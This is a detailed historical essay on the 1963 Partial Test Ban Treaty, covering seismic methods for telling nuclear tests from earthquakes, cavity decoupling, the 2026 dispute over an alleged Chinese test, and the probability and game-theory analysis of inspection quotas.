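Officials in Washington thought the Soviet wording would let a party leave the treaty for any reason at 90 days' notice. They called this a "totally illusory arrangement" in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, and expected the Senate to reject it. Part of the solution was to change the translation. Harriman proposed on 22 July to keep the Russian text and use "extraordinary events" and "subject matter" in the English, according to the State Department's *Telegram 271 from Moscow, July 22*.

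In the final text, published by the Argentine institute IRI (1963), a party may leave with three months' notice if "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have put its supreme interests at risk. Each government judges for itself whether this has happened, so the clause is much closer to Gromyko's version than to the one Harriman first demanded. The United States still accepted the clause. According to the Office of the Historian, McCone had said on 21 July that he could accept withdrawal on such terms, though he would have liked shorter notice.

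The treaty has no article on inspection and does not set up control posts, unmanned seismic stations or an international organisation to collect data. According to NTI's *Partial Test Ban Treaty (PTBT)*, the parties understood that each could monitor the others by its national technical means. If a government believed that another had cheated, it could complain publicly or withdraw, but the treaty gave it no right to inspect the suspected site.

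### How well outside monitoring covered the three environments

The United States already had its own network, the Atomic Energy Detection System, run by the Air Force. It detected atmospheric tests with acoustic, electromagnetic and seismic sensors, and radioactive debris could confirm their readings. It monitored underwater tests mainly by sound. In August 1963 the Air Force was still planning new stations in Scandinavia, East Asia and the Southern Hemisphere to make coverage worldwide.

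Detection of small atmospheric tests was less certain. The 1958 experts had estimated that their system could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton, but that system relied on control posts inside the Soviet Union and elsewhere. The 1963 treaty provided no such posts, so the estimate does not show what the American network could detect from outside. That network quickly detected a Soviet test in 1961, but the explosion was 100 kilotons or more, too large to show whether the network could detect small ones.

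Leaving underground tests out of the ban made this weakness less serious. A country that wanted to test a one-kiloton weapon could do so legally underground, at a higher cost but with no risk of being accused of a violation. Very large weapons were harder to test underground, but they were the easiest to detect in the air.

This argument is weaker for tests at high altitude and in space. A government could not use underground tests to learn how a nuclear explosion affects incoming missiles or radio signals high above the earth, and monitoring was weakest at those heights. Teller had warned in 1958 about "interplanetary" tests. Eisenhower's offer of April 1959 covered tests only up to 50 kilometres because there were no agreed controls above that height. A few weeks later, an American working group was still considering how to detect higher tests from the ground, according to a document in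 the ICAAD archive.

The governments banned nuclear tests in space before their best means of monitoring them was ready. By August 1963 the United States had some means of detecting such tests, but the satellites meant for the job were still only planned. Adrian Fisher of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency strongly supported the satellites, partly because he thought the "mere existence of surveillance satellites in orbit" would show American determination to police the treaty.

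They could accept this because a secret test in space would have been so difficult. A country would have had to launch the bomb with instruments to measure the explosion, then get the results back to earth unnoticed. McNamara recalled in 2003 that military officials had warned that the Soviet Union might test behind the moon. The moon would have hidden the flash, but such a test would have been very expensive for the information it gave about a weapon.

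Detecting an explosion also did not always show who was responsible. An explosion in mid-ocean or far out in space could be the work of any country able to send a bomb there. In 1963 few countries could, so this was less of a problem than it might have become later.

### The Joint Chiefs' safeguards and the Senate vote

The negotiators initialled the treaty on 25 July. Kennedy told Americans the next day that it had risks but was "safer by far for the United States than an unlimited nuclear arms race". He still needed the Joint Chiefs' support.

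In their statement of 12 August, the Chiefs repeated that the Soviet Union was ahead in high-yield weapons, and they feared that "euphoria in the world" would make the West less vigilant. They nevertheless concluded that the advantages were greater, including a deeper split between the Soviet Union and China, provided that the government adopted four safeguards:

- an "aggressive" programme of underground tests
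- strong weapons laboratories that would continue to make progress
- readiness to resume atmospheric tests if national security required it
- better monitoring of nuclear activities abroad

Kaysen later called this a "high price". Better monitoring helped to enforce the treaty, and readiness to test gave the United States a credible response if the Soviet Union broke it. To stay ready, the government kept ships, aircraft, laboratories and staff available until 1993, at a total cost of between 1.6 and 3 billion dollars. The promise of underground tests committed the United States to making full use of the testing that the treaty still allowed, and did nothing to help detect violations.

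This may have surprised the Soviet government. The memorandum in Taylor's papers describes a conversation in which Rusk and Thompson encouraged Dobrynin to consider an atmospheric ban, since it would help the Soviet Union catch up in tactical weapons. Thompson may also have suggested that the United States would hold back on underground tests unless the Soviet Union carried out too many, but the writer had conflicting records and was not sure he had said this. If he had, the writer thought, Soviet leaders must have seen the safeguards as "a low blow".

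Meanwhile, McNamara was presenting the treaty as a way to preserve the American lead. In early August he told West German Chancellor Konrad Adenauer that the United States would keep atomic technology that the Soviet Union would "never be able to obtain".

Teller and right-wing Republicans attacked the treaty, but it was popular with the public and the Chiefs had now endorsed it. After hearings and almost three weeks of debate, the Senate approved it on 24 September by 80 votes to 19. It would have failed if fifteen of its supporters had voted against it. The treaty came into force on 10 October 1963.

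## Whether instruments could tell a test from an earthquake

Neither side had much evidence about whether seismometers could tell small underground tests from earthquakes. When the experts met in Geneva in July 1958, there had been only one contained underground nuclear explosion, and for the next three years every new one was in Nevada. Seismologists learned most of what could have settled the dispute only after the governments had signed the test ban treaty.

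### How seismologists separate explosions from earthquakes

Explosions and earthquakes both send out several types of seismic wave. P-waves are compression waves, like sound, that travel through the deep earth and reach a distant station first. Surface waves travel along the ground and oscillate much more slowly, about once every 20 seconds compared with roughly once a second for P-waves. According to Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, the negotiators before 1963 considered almost nothing but P-waves.

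Each station records many small signals every day, so analysts must first work out which signals at different stations came from the same event. They then calculate the event's location and depth from the arrival times of its P-waves.

Location and depth alone distinguish most earthquakes from tests, since nobody can drill a test shaft 30 kilometres deep. The seismologist Lynn Sykes and colleagues later studied seismic events of magnitude 4.5 or more and could identify 90 percent as earthquakes because the events were deeper than 30 kilometres or more than 25 kilometres out at sea.

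But early depth estimates could be badly wrong. In December 1961 the United States fired Gnome, a three-kiloton explosion in salt in New Mexico, about 350 metres down. The depth calculated from seismic data was about 130 kilometres, which would have classed it as an earthquake. The calculated location was also far enough off that the real site would have been outside the 200 square kilometres open to inspectors under the Soviet criteria. Seismic waves travel through the crust at different speeds in different regions, and seismologists could correct for this only where they had already measured those speeds.

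The 1958 experts relied on the direction of the first motion, but this method worked poorly. A P-wave often grows gradually out of the background noise, so nobody can tell whether the trace moved up or down first. Richards and Zavales call the method "very unreliable".

The method that succeeded compares surface waves with P-waves. An explosion is a short, compact push, whereas an earthquake is a slip along a fault that may be kilometres long, which produces much stronger surface waves. Seismologists give each event two magnitudes, one from its P-waves (mb) and one from its surface waves (Ms). Both scales are logarithmic, so one unit means a tenfold difference in the size of the wave. An explosion has a lower Ms than an earthquake with the same mb.

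James Brune and colleagues published an early version of this result in June 1963, a month before the Moscow talks. They compared more than 100 earthquakes with 35 explosions and found that most of the earthquakes had surface waves 5 to 10 times larger than the largest from any explosion with similar short-period waves. A later American test in the Aleutian Islands had an Ms of 3.9, while an earthquake with the same mb would have had an Ms of about 6.1, so the test's surface waves were about 1/160 the size. In Nevada the average difference was smaller, just over six times, but a study completed in 1971 found that explosions and earthquakes there still formed separate groups below mb 4. The method fails when an explosion's surface waves are too small to detect above the noise.

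American scientists had known for years that surface waves might help. In January 1959 the Panel on Seismic Improvement, whose members included Hans Bethe and several leading seismologists, noted that the Geneva network depended mainly on first motion. The panel listed surface waves among four promising additions and estimated, conservatively, that they could identify a quarter of the events equivalent to five kilotons or more as natural. Richards and Zavales write that the successful method came too late to affect the talks. The panel's report suggests that the basic idea came in time, but that seismologists did not yet have enough recordings to make it a reliable rule.

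### How magnitude relates to yield

To say how large an explosion a network can detect, seismologists have to convert magnitude into yield. They do this by plotting the magnitudes of explosions of known yield and fitting a line. With *Y* as the yield in kilotons and logarithms to base 10, Richards and Zavales give these two results:

- Nevada Test Site, in wet tuff (1981): *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y*
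- Balapan, part of the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan (1992): *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*

An explosion of five kilotons, for which log *Y* is 0.70, has a magnitude of 3.92 + 0.81 × 0.70, or about 4.5, in Nevada. At Balapan its magnitude is 4.45 + 0.75 × 0.70, or nearly 5.0. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to the Balapan explosion would estimate its yield at 20 kilotons, four times the true figure.

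The two sites differ partly because some rock passes on more of an explosion's energy as seismic waves, and partly because the earth beneath some regions weakens the waves more as they travel. The difference mattered politically after 1974, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) found that analysts who did not allow properly for the differences between the sites had overestimated Soviet yields and wrongly accused the Soviet Union of cheating. By the formulas above, someone using the Nevada line would have estimated a legal 150-kiloton test at Balapan at about 470 kilotons.

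Before 1963 the same difference would have favoured a test ban. The magnitude 4.75 threshold that the United States proposed in 1960 was supposed to correspond to about 20 kilotons, but it later turned out to correspond to about 10 kilotons in Nevada tuff and only 2.5 at the Kazakh site. The tests that the Soviet Union could have hidden there were therefore much smaller than American officials assumed.

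Loose, dry ground has the opposite effect. American researchers found that an explosion in alluvium (loose sediment) gave a signal only one-seventh as large as one in tuff and one-fourteenth as large as one in granite. By the Nevada formula, a sevenfold loss of signal means that an 11-kiloton explosion in alluvium gives the same signal as a one-kiloton explosion in tuff. In 1962 a panel under Paul Nitze of the Defense Department estimated that the system proposed in the Western draft treaty could detect explosions of 1.5 to 3 kilotons in tuff but only 10 to 20 kilotons in alluvium. McCone's record of his February 1963 talk with Foster gives 10 to 20 kilotons for tuff, probably a slip for alluvium. Foster pointed out that an explosion in alluvium would also probably leave a visible crater.

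Magnitude estimates for a single event also vary, with a standard deviation of 0.20 to 0.25 units even after corrections, according to Evernden and Marsh. An error of that size means roughly a factor of two in yield. Averaging over many stations reduces the error, but there were few calibrated stations in the late 1950s, so the uncertainty was considerable.

### Rainier and Hardtack II

The United States already had detection stations around the Soviet Union in the 1950s. According to *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*, they could identify explosions of ten kilotons or more in the air, on the surface or just below it, with 90 to 100 percent reliability. Deep underground explosions were a new problem, which began with the Rainier test of September 1957.

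The Rainier test had a yield of 1.7 kilotons. The Atomic Energy Commission announced that instruments had detected it no more than 250 miles (400 kilometres) away. After scientists who knew this was wrong protested, the Commission raised the distance to 3,700 kilometres because a station in Alaska had recorded the test. The new figure made the test seem easier to detect than it was, because the Alaskan record for the same 24 hours contained many other signals about as strong, and nobody could have picked out the explosion without knowing when to look. Worldwide, about ten earthquakes a day produce waves of that size.

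In October 1958, after the experts had extrapolated their estimates from Rainier, the United States conducted a test series called Hardtack II. Accounts differ on how much seismic evidence it produced. Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, counts seven underground explosions, five of which produced significant seismic waves. Richards and Zavales count eight and consider only two, Logan (5 kilotons) and Blanca (about 20 kilotons), good enough to judge the Geneva network by.

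American seismologists concluded that the seven best stations had recorded Rainier unusually strongly, and lowered its magnitude from 4.25 to 4.06. A given yield therefore produced a weaker signal than the experts had thought, and since small earthquakes are more common than large ones, more earthquakes would resemble a test of that yield. The seismologists also found that reading the first motion required a signal three times as strong as the background noise, not twice as the experts had assumed. Fewer of those earthquakes could therefore be ruled out, which multiplied the first effect.

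On 5 January 1959 the American delegate, James Wadsworth, told his Soviet counterpart, Semyon Tsarapkin, that the Geneva network would reach its promised performance at about 20 kilotons instead of five. The experts had expected 20 to 100 earthquakes a year that nobody could distinguish from five-kiloton explosions. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, then told Congress the number was 700 to 3,000 worldwide, with 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China. By the early 1970s seismologists had found that the true number for those two countries was about zero.

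### Two readings of the same explosions

Soviet and Western scientists argued about the new data in Geneva in November and December 1959. The Soviet delegation first criticized the American seismometer, the Benioff, because it differed from the instrument the experts had specified in 1958. Fisk replied that no existing instrument, Soviet or otherwise, met that specification.

The Soviet scientists had a stronger argument about which readings to use. P-waves are weak between roughly 1,000 and 2,000 kilometres from their source, because a layer in the upper mantle bends them away. Readings from this "shadow zone" lowered the average magnitude, and the Soviet seismologist Yurii Riznichenko wanted to leave them out. Romney insisted on using all the data. The statistician John Tukey said that most of his profession would look at anyone who followed the Soviet procedure "in a very peculiar way".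 For the Blanca test, the Americans calculated a magnitude of 4.8 and the Soviet side 5.1.

The two delegations then fitted different lines to the same few explosions. The table compares these lines with Romney's 1960 line and with the later results for the two test sites.

| Formula | Magnitude of a 1-kiloton explosion | Yield at magnitude 4.75 |
|---|---|---|
| American scientists, 1959: 3.65 + log *Y* | 3.65 | 13 kt |
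| Soviet scientists, 1959: 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y* | 4.20 | 7 kt |
| Romney, 1960: 3.9 + ⅔ log *Y* | 3.90 | 19 kt |
| Nevada, 1981: 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y* | 3.92 | about 10 kt |
| Balapan, 1992: 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y* | 4.45 | 2.5 kt |

At one kiloton the lines differed by just over half a unit, which greatly changed the estimated number of earthquakes larger than a one-kiloton explosion. In 1958 the experts had estimated 10,000 a year worldwide. The Americans now said 25,000. The Soviet delegation said 7,400 and later 3,000, according to Barth.

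The later Nevada formula gives a magnitude almost exactly halfway between the two delegations' figures. Seismologists now count about 7,500 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more, and roughly ten times as many for each unit the threshold is lowered. On that basis, about 9,000 earthquakes a year are larger than a one-kiloton explosion in Nevada, close to the experts' original estimate. About 2,700 are larger than a one-kiloton explosion at Balapan, close to the final Soviet figure. The Soviet scientists had not shown this, since they were also fitting Nevada data, but their figure was a much better guide to how many earthquakes a monitor of Soviet tests would face.

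The scientists also failed to agree on rules for deciding which events inspectors could visit. Jacobson and Stein report that the Americans thought the Soviet criteria would have classified Logan and Blanca as earthquakes. Fedorov complained that the American criteria left most events under suspicion. The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky later told Congress that a skilled seismologist might already do better by using additional methods, but that nobody could yet turn those methods into rules for unskilled operators. The American scientists' estimates partly reflected their expectation that the control posts would have fairly unskilled staff.

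Barth points out that every scientist's position matched his nationality, although the Americans disagreed among themselves about whether a ban was desirable. The British came closest to an exception, accepting most of the American conclusions but not the figures for magnitude or the number of equivalent earthquakes. Barth found no evidence in the records that either side argued for anything it did not believe. With so few data points, honest scientists could defend several lines, and each delegation chose the one that suited its government.

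### Vela and the corrected earthquake count

Kistiakowsky's 1959 estimate of about 1,715 seismic events a year in the Soviet Union at half a kiloton was similar in kind to Romney's. These estimates began to fall once the United States paid for better seismology. Before 1960 the field received about $0.7 million a year in national support. Lloyd Berkner's Panel on Seismic Improvement recommended about $18 million a year for research and new instruments, and the government largely followed the advice through Project Vela.

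Vela paid for a worldwide network of about 125 standard stations, most of them outside the United States. Researchers also tested seismometers in deep boreholes, where the signal-to-noise ratio was five to ten times higher than at the surface. Combining the signals from many seismometers at one site improved detection further. One such array, in Oklahoma, could apparently detect magnitude 4 events more than 2,000 miles away. But Romney told Congress in 1962 that it could not reliably identify anything much below five kilotons.

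Supporters of a ban also got some good news from Gnome, the explosion that the seismic data had located so badly. American scientists had expected an explosion in salt to produce a signal about two and a half times smaller than one in tuff. Instead Gnome, at three kilotons, produced larger signals than Logan had at five, and stations in Japan and Sweden recorded it. This was the Americans' first clear sign that they could not apply the Nevada formula everywhere.

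In the summer of 1962, American officials used more recent and better data to lower their estimates of how many earthquakes occurred in the Soviet Union. The old estimates had been extrapolated from records of just two years, 1932 and 1936.

| Shallow Soviet earthquakes a year | Old estimate | 1962 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Above magnitude 4.75 | 100 | 40 |
| Above magnitude 4.0 | 600 | 170 |

Of the 40 larger ones, only about 10 to 15 a year would stay unidentified. If Kistiakowsky's figure was too high by the same proportion as the estimate for magnitude 4.0, it should have been about 490. Even that lower figure assumes an explosion in Nevada rock. By the Balapan formula, a half-kiloton explosion has a magnitude of about 4.2, and fewer than 170 shallow Soviet earthquakes a year were that strong.

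### How secrecy slowed the correction

Thin data explains the overestimate itself, but secrecy on both sides made such mistakes harder to find and correct.

In March 1960 Soviet engineers set off 660 tons of chemical explosive underground in Kirgizia, now Kyrgyzstan. Soviet scientists told the Americans that the seismic waves were as strong as those from a five-kiloton nuclear explosion under Rainier conditions. Richards and Zavales consider this comparison about right. It was an early sign that explosions in Soviet rock gave stronger signals than explosions of the same size under Rainier conditions. The American physicist Albert Latter said at the time that he did not accept the comparison because the Soviet side had given no "confirmatory details".

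The West also had evidence that it did not use. On 11 October 1961 the Soviet Union carried out its first underground nuclear test. Its magnitude was about 4.8, which corresponds to about three kilotons by the Balapan formula. Six stations of the new American network and one in Sweden recorded it, and a Swedish researcher apparently identified it as nuclear, yet most published lists left it out until the 1980s. When the Atomic Energy Commission announced a Soviet underground test of 40 to 50 kilotons in February 1962, supporters of a ban praised the quick detection, but few if any of them knew about the much smaller October test. Knowing that foreign stations had recorded it would have helped them, since the argument in 1963 was about explosions of this size.

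Outside scientists could not reliably relate magnitude to yield until governments published the yields of their tests. The 1971 Nevada study showed that surface waves could identify explosions below magnitude 4, but it was not released for several years. In the 1950s, even ordinary earthquake recordings were on paper and rarely seen outside the institution that owned them.

### Decoupling

Even with better seismology, a tester could try to weaken the signal on purpose. In 1958, at Teller's suggestion, the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, began to study explosions in large underground cavities. A bomb packed tightly in rock crushes and permanently deforms the rock around it. If the cavity is large enough, the pressure on its walls is low enough for the rock to spring back, and much less energy leaves as seismic waves. Latter and colleagues calculated that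 this could reduce the signal by a factor of up to 300. At that maximum, a 300-kiloton explosion, 20 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, would produce the same seismic signal as a one-kiloton explosion packed in rock.

In March 1959 Berkner's panel estimated that a large cavity would weaken an explosion's seismic signal by a factor of about ten, depending on the rock. Bethe, who wanted a test ban, checked the theory and presented it in Geneva with Latter, who opposed one. Bethe recalled that "the Russians seemed stunned by the theory of the big hole", which implied that the West thought them capable of cheating on a massive scale. One Soviet scientist argued that a cavity would make no difference, and another that it might strengthen the signal. Richards and Zavales write that the Soviet side eventually accepted the theory but doubted it would work in practice, while Barth describes only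 a rejection. According to Jacobson and Stein, Khrushchev conceded in a January 1960 speech that it might be possible to camouflage some underground explosions.

Experiments confirmed that decoupling weakens signals, but did not confirm the factor of 300. British scientists exploded small TNT charges in cavities in the summer of 1959. Project Cowboy, a series of American chemical explosions in salt in early 1960, also supported the theory but showed a smaller reduction. In March 1963 Romney was still telling Congress that decoupling could weaken signals by a factor of 200.

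The nuclear experiments came too late for the treaty. In 1962 the United States planned to dig a cavity for a 100-ton explosion, which would take a year and cost $3.2 million. Richards and Zavales report that by 1965 the programme had spent more than that without starting to dig. They take this as a sign of how hard decoupling is, even for a country that doesn't need to hide it. The experimenters instead used a nuclear explosion to make the cavity. In October 1964 they fired Salmon, an explosion of about five kilotons, tightly packed in a salt dome in Mississippi. In December 1966 they fired Sterling, of about 0.4 kilotons, in the cavity Salmon had left. The cavity reduced Sterling's apparent yield by a factor of about 70.

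This is still the largest reduction on record, according to a 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, as summarised in Liang (2026), *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. The Academies expected a factor of only 20 to 40 in harder rock. A fully decoupled ten-kiloton explosion would therefore register as about 140 tons in salt, or 250 to 500 tons in harder rock.

A cavity's volume has to grow roughly in proportion to the yield, so a ten-kiloton test would need a hole with about 25 times the volume of Sterling's. The tester would have to dig it and dispose of the material without anyone noticing, keep the radioactive gas in, and repeat the work for each test in a series unless the cavity survived. The tester also could not be sure in advance how much the cavity would muffle the explosion. Teller and Latter had found a real weakness in seismic monitoring, but they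 overstated how large an explosion a cavity could hide.

### What instruments can detect now

The comprehensive test ban treaty of 1996 is not yet in force, but its organisation in Vienna runs a worldwide monitoring network. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation, says the network can detect nuclear explosions of about 500 tons or more. Liang reports that seismologists may be able to detect explosions of only a few tons where they have recordings of earlier tests to compare with a new signal.

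More sensitive instruments also detect more small earthquakes that analysts have to explain. *Winnowing Wheat from Chaff* (Shea) describes how, after 1963, the American intelligence community had to pick out a dozen or so Soviet tests a year from hundreds of seismic events. In August 1997 American officials leaked a report of a suspected Russian test near the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya. *Anatomy of a False Alarm* (Sykes 1997) showed that the event was an earthquake.

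A dispute over an alleged Chinese test shows how hard it still is to identify very small events. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of conducting a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and of using decoupling to hide its tests. He also said China was preparing tests with yields of hundreds of tons. Another American official later placed the 2020 event near Lop Nur, the Chinese test site, and gave its magnitude as 2.75. China called the charge "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume testing.

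Floyd replied on the day of DiNanno's speech that the network had detected nothing that looked like a nuclear test. On 17 February he added that it had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, far below the 500-ton level, and that the data were not enough to determine their cause. The coordinates he gave are well over 100 kilometres from the test site and about 60 kilometres from each other. The two statements are compatible, because the network can record an event that does not look like an explosion, though Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, finds the change between them hard to explain.

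NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute, estimated that if the signal came from an explosion, the yield was 3 to 15 tons. It found strong compression waves compared with shear waves, which can indicate an explosion, but small earthquakes can produce the same pattern. NORSAR had good data from only one station, in Kazakhstan, and could neither confirm nor refute the accusation.

If decoupling in hard rock reduces the signal by 20 to 40 times, a signal equivalent to 3 to 15 tons could come from an explosion of 60 to 600 tons. The seismic evidence therefore fits a test of the kind DiNanno described, but it also fits a small earthquake. The type of rock also matters. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test*, consider the area suitable for decoupling because of its salt, whereas Liang notes that China's known tests there were in granite or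 other rock.

Rodgers and Bermudez also compared satellite images of the site's northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. This is weak evidence against a test, since the site is large and a tunnel test need not leave marks on the surface. No one has announced finding radioactive material, which would be the best proof of a test. The United States may have secret evidence, but what it has published is not enough to tell whether China conducted a test. On-site inspectors might have found out, but the 1996 treaty allows inspections only once it is in force.

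The United States is now trying to close this gap. On 30 September 2026 it set off chemical explosives in a tunnel at the Nevada test site to study the signals that decoupled explosions produce. NNSA, the agency that runs the site, says scientists recorded ground motion, low-frequency sound and electromagnetic signals, and sampled chemicals and radioactive tracers (NNSA 2026). A cavity that muffles seismic waves may still let gas escape, so these other measurements could help when seismic measurements fail.

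### Who was right in 1963

For explosions above about 20 kilotons, the Soviet government was largely right that national instruments were enough. The West quickly identified the test of February 1962, and Ormsby-Gore accepted in January 1963 that explosions this large were not the problem. A decoupled test could have been an exception, but it would have needed an enormous cavity.

The Soviet claim about explosions between 5 and 20 kilotons went beyond the evidence at the time, but it later proved correct for ordinary explosions in most kinds of rock. Sykes and colleagues found that depth and location identified 90 percent of events above magnitude 4.5 (about five kilotons in Nevada) as earthquakes, and that surface waves classified the rest. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963. Khrushchev was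 therefore nearly right when he predicted that American scientists would agree with him within five years. But Ormsby-Gore was right that no seismologist could identify every event when he said so.

Whether instruments could tell a test of one to five kilotons from an earthquake depended on the rock. In Kazakhstan magnitude 4.5 corresponds to little more than one kiloton, so once the surface-wave method was in use, the Soviet Union could not have tested there in this range without risking discovery. In alluvium seismometers might have missed even a larger test, though aerial photography might have revealed it. The 170 or so control posts of the 1958 plan would have lowered the limit by one unit of magnitude, to about 3, well below one kiloton at either site. After the West gave up the international posts, the two sides argued about inspections that the posts would have made less necessary.

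Opponents of a comprehensive ban were right that the Soviet Union could have conducted tests below one kiloton, or decoupled tests of several kilotons, without being identified. More inspections would have done little to detect tests too weak to register. Seismology could not help determine whether such tests were worth the trouble.

Evernden (1985), in *Politics, technology, and the test ban*, argued that seismologists had solved all the technical problems by then, and that governments had used verification as an excuse all along. This fits the officials who wanted to keep testing regardless of what the instruments could do. It is less fair to Eisenhower, who wanted a ban and gave up on controlling underground tests in 1959 after his science adviser showed him a count of Soviet earthquakes that was several times too high.

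## Whether the gap between three and seven inspections blocked a comprehensive ban

A compromise on the number of inspections would probably not have produced a comprehensive ban, because the governments disagreed about much more than the number. Seismometers could not identify every event in 1963, so a ban would have depended partly on inspectors. The United States asked for seven inspections a year, and the Soviet Union offered three at most. Kennedy was privately willing to accept five, so the real gap may have been only two. Seven inspections rather than three would have roughly doubled the chance of catching a series of secret tests, so the American demand had some technical basis.

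### The odds of visiting a test

Suppose that *N* seismic events in a year remain unidentified, that *k* of them are secret tests, and that inspectors visit *n* of the *N* events at random. If C(*N*, *n*) stands for the number of ways to choose *n* events out of *N*, then C(*N* − *k*, *n*) of those choices miss every test. The chance of visiting at least one test is therefore:

1 − C(*N* − *k*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

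For a single test this is *n*/*N*. McNamara expected about 60 suspicious events a year, so if only one was a test, three inspections would have had a 5 percent chance of reaching it. If five of the 60 were tests, the first inspection would miss them all with probability 55/60, the second with probability 54/59 and the third with probability 53/58. The product is 0.77, so the chance of reaching at least one test would be 23 percent.

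The table gives the percentage chance for four quotas: the Soviet offer of three, Kennedy's private minimum of five, the American demand of seven, and the 12 the United States had asked for in 1961.

| Situation | 3 visits | 5 visits | 7 visits | 12 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test among 60 events | 5 | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Five tests among 60 events | 23 | 36 | 47 | 69 |
| Eight tests among 60 events | 35 | 52 | 65 | 85 |
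| One test among 25 events | 12 | 20 | 28 | 48 |
| Five tests among 25 events | 50 | 71 | 84 | 98 |

A single test would probably have escaped under any of these quotas, but a weapons programme was more likely to be caught. If a country carried out in one year the eight tests that Livermore's fusion device might have needed, the chance of catching at least one would rise from 35 percent with three inspections to 65 percent with seven.

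Six random inspections among 60 events would have only a 10 percent chance of reaching a single test, and a 42 percent chance of reaching at least one of five. McNamara nevertheless thought six were enough "to foreclose a significant test". He must have expected inspectors to choose much better than at random, or thought that a modest risk of being caught would deter the Soviet Union.

The number of unidentified events mattered as much as the quota. Three inspections among 25 events give a 12 percent chance of reaching a single test, about the same as seven inspections among 60. The two governments could therefore have gained as much from better seismometers that cut the unidentified events from 60 to 25 as from four more inspections. With the 1,715 events a year that Kistiakowsky mistakenly reported to Eisenhower in 1959, even 100 inspections would have had only a 26 percent chance of reaching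 at least one of five tests, and seven would have had a 2 percent chance.

### Tips and failed visits

Inspectors would have used intelligence to choose which events to inspect, rather than choosing at random. Foster thought that intelligence could explain about half of the unidentified events, which would have cut the list to about 25. The shorter list would have helped only if analysts had not crossed off a real test, and a government planning a test would have tried to make it look like the events they usually dismissed.

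Intelligence could also point directly to a test site. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance of a tip that leads inspectors to one of five tests, and that they otherwise choose at random among 60 events. The chance of reaching a test rises from 23 to 46 percent with three inspections and from 47 to 63 percent with seven. The smaller quota gains more because following up a good tip takes only one inspection.

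If inspectors who reach the site of a test have only an even chance of finding proof, the chance of exposing at least one of five tests among 60 events falls to 12 percent with three inspections and 26 percent with seven. Harold Brown thought in 1959 that the chance of a successful inspection was "very small". If it was one in ten, the chance of exposing a test would have been about 2 percent with three inspections and about 6 percent with seven.

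### How much risk deters a tester

A 47 percent chance of discovery sounds much better than 23 percent, but either could be enough to deter cheating, or too little. Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection deters a government only if it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. He considered four kinds of consequence:

- the reaction of world opinion
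- the political reaction of the injured country
- military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement
- measures that go further than this

If *p* is the chance of discovery, *G* the gain from testing undiscovered and *L* the loss from discovery, a country can expect to lose more than it gains by cheating when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*G*. For this to hold, the loss must be at least 3.3 times the gain if the chance of discovery is 23 percent, but only about 1.1 times the gain if it is 47 percent.

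Three inspections could therefore have deterred a Soviet government that valued the treaty highly. Khrushchev made roughly this argument when he spoke of the "sobering effect" of inspections. But the Joint Chiefs doubted that the United States would act on proof of cheating. If they were right, the Soviet Union might have lost so little by being caught that even seven inspections would not have deterred a test.

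### Inspection games

The formula assumes that the tester ignores what the inspectors do. But a tester could count the inspections and wait until the quota ran out, as Dean feared. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what an opponent does, can show how much waiting would help the tester.

Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, analysed the problem for RAND during the talks and gave seismic events under a test ban as one example. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995), in *Inspection Games*, trace the study of inspection games to the arms control problems of the 1960s and describe its later use wherever inspectors have limited resources. Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection Games in Arms Control*, divide the work on arms control into three phases, the first of which centred on the test ban.

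In the basic game, a fixed number of events occur one after another. At each event, the inspector decides whether to use one of the remaining inspections, and the tester decides whether to test or wait. The tester sees every inspection and can test only once. If the inspector inspects a test, the inspector gains 1 point and the tester loses 1. If a test goes uninspected, the scores are reversed. If there is no test, both get 0.

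Let *v*(*n*, *m*) be the inspector's expected score when *n* events and *m* inspections remain and both sides play as well as they can. The outcome of the next event depends on both choices:

| | Tester waits | Tester tests |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits | *v*(*n* − 1, *m* − 1) | 1 |
| Inspector does not visit | *v*(*n* − 1, *m*) | −1 |

The score is −1 when no inspections remain, because the tester can test safely. It is 0 when there are at least as many inspections as events, because the inspector can visit them all, so the tester will not test. One can work out every larger game from these two facts.

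The smallest interesting case has two events and one inspection. If the tester waits at the first event and the inspector inspects it, the tester can safely test at the second, and the inspector scores −1. If the tester waits and the inspector saves the inspection, it covers the second event, and the score is 0.

If the inspector visits the first event with probability *p*, the expected score is −*p* if the tester waits and *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 if the tester tests. The tester will choose whichever is worse for the inspector, so the inspector does best by making the two scores equal. That gives *p* = 1/3 and an expected score of −1/3. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) shows that the tester should also test at the first event with probability 1/3.

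### What the games imply for the quota

In the small game the inspector keeps the inspection in reserve two times out of three, much as Dean and Foster said the United States would have to do. With more events, the need for a reserve almost disappears. Dresher found a general formula for the inspector's score:

*v*(*n*, *m*) = −C(*n* − 1, *m*) / [C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *m*)]

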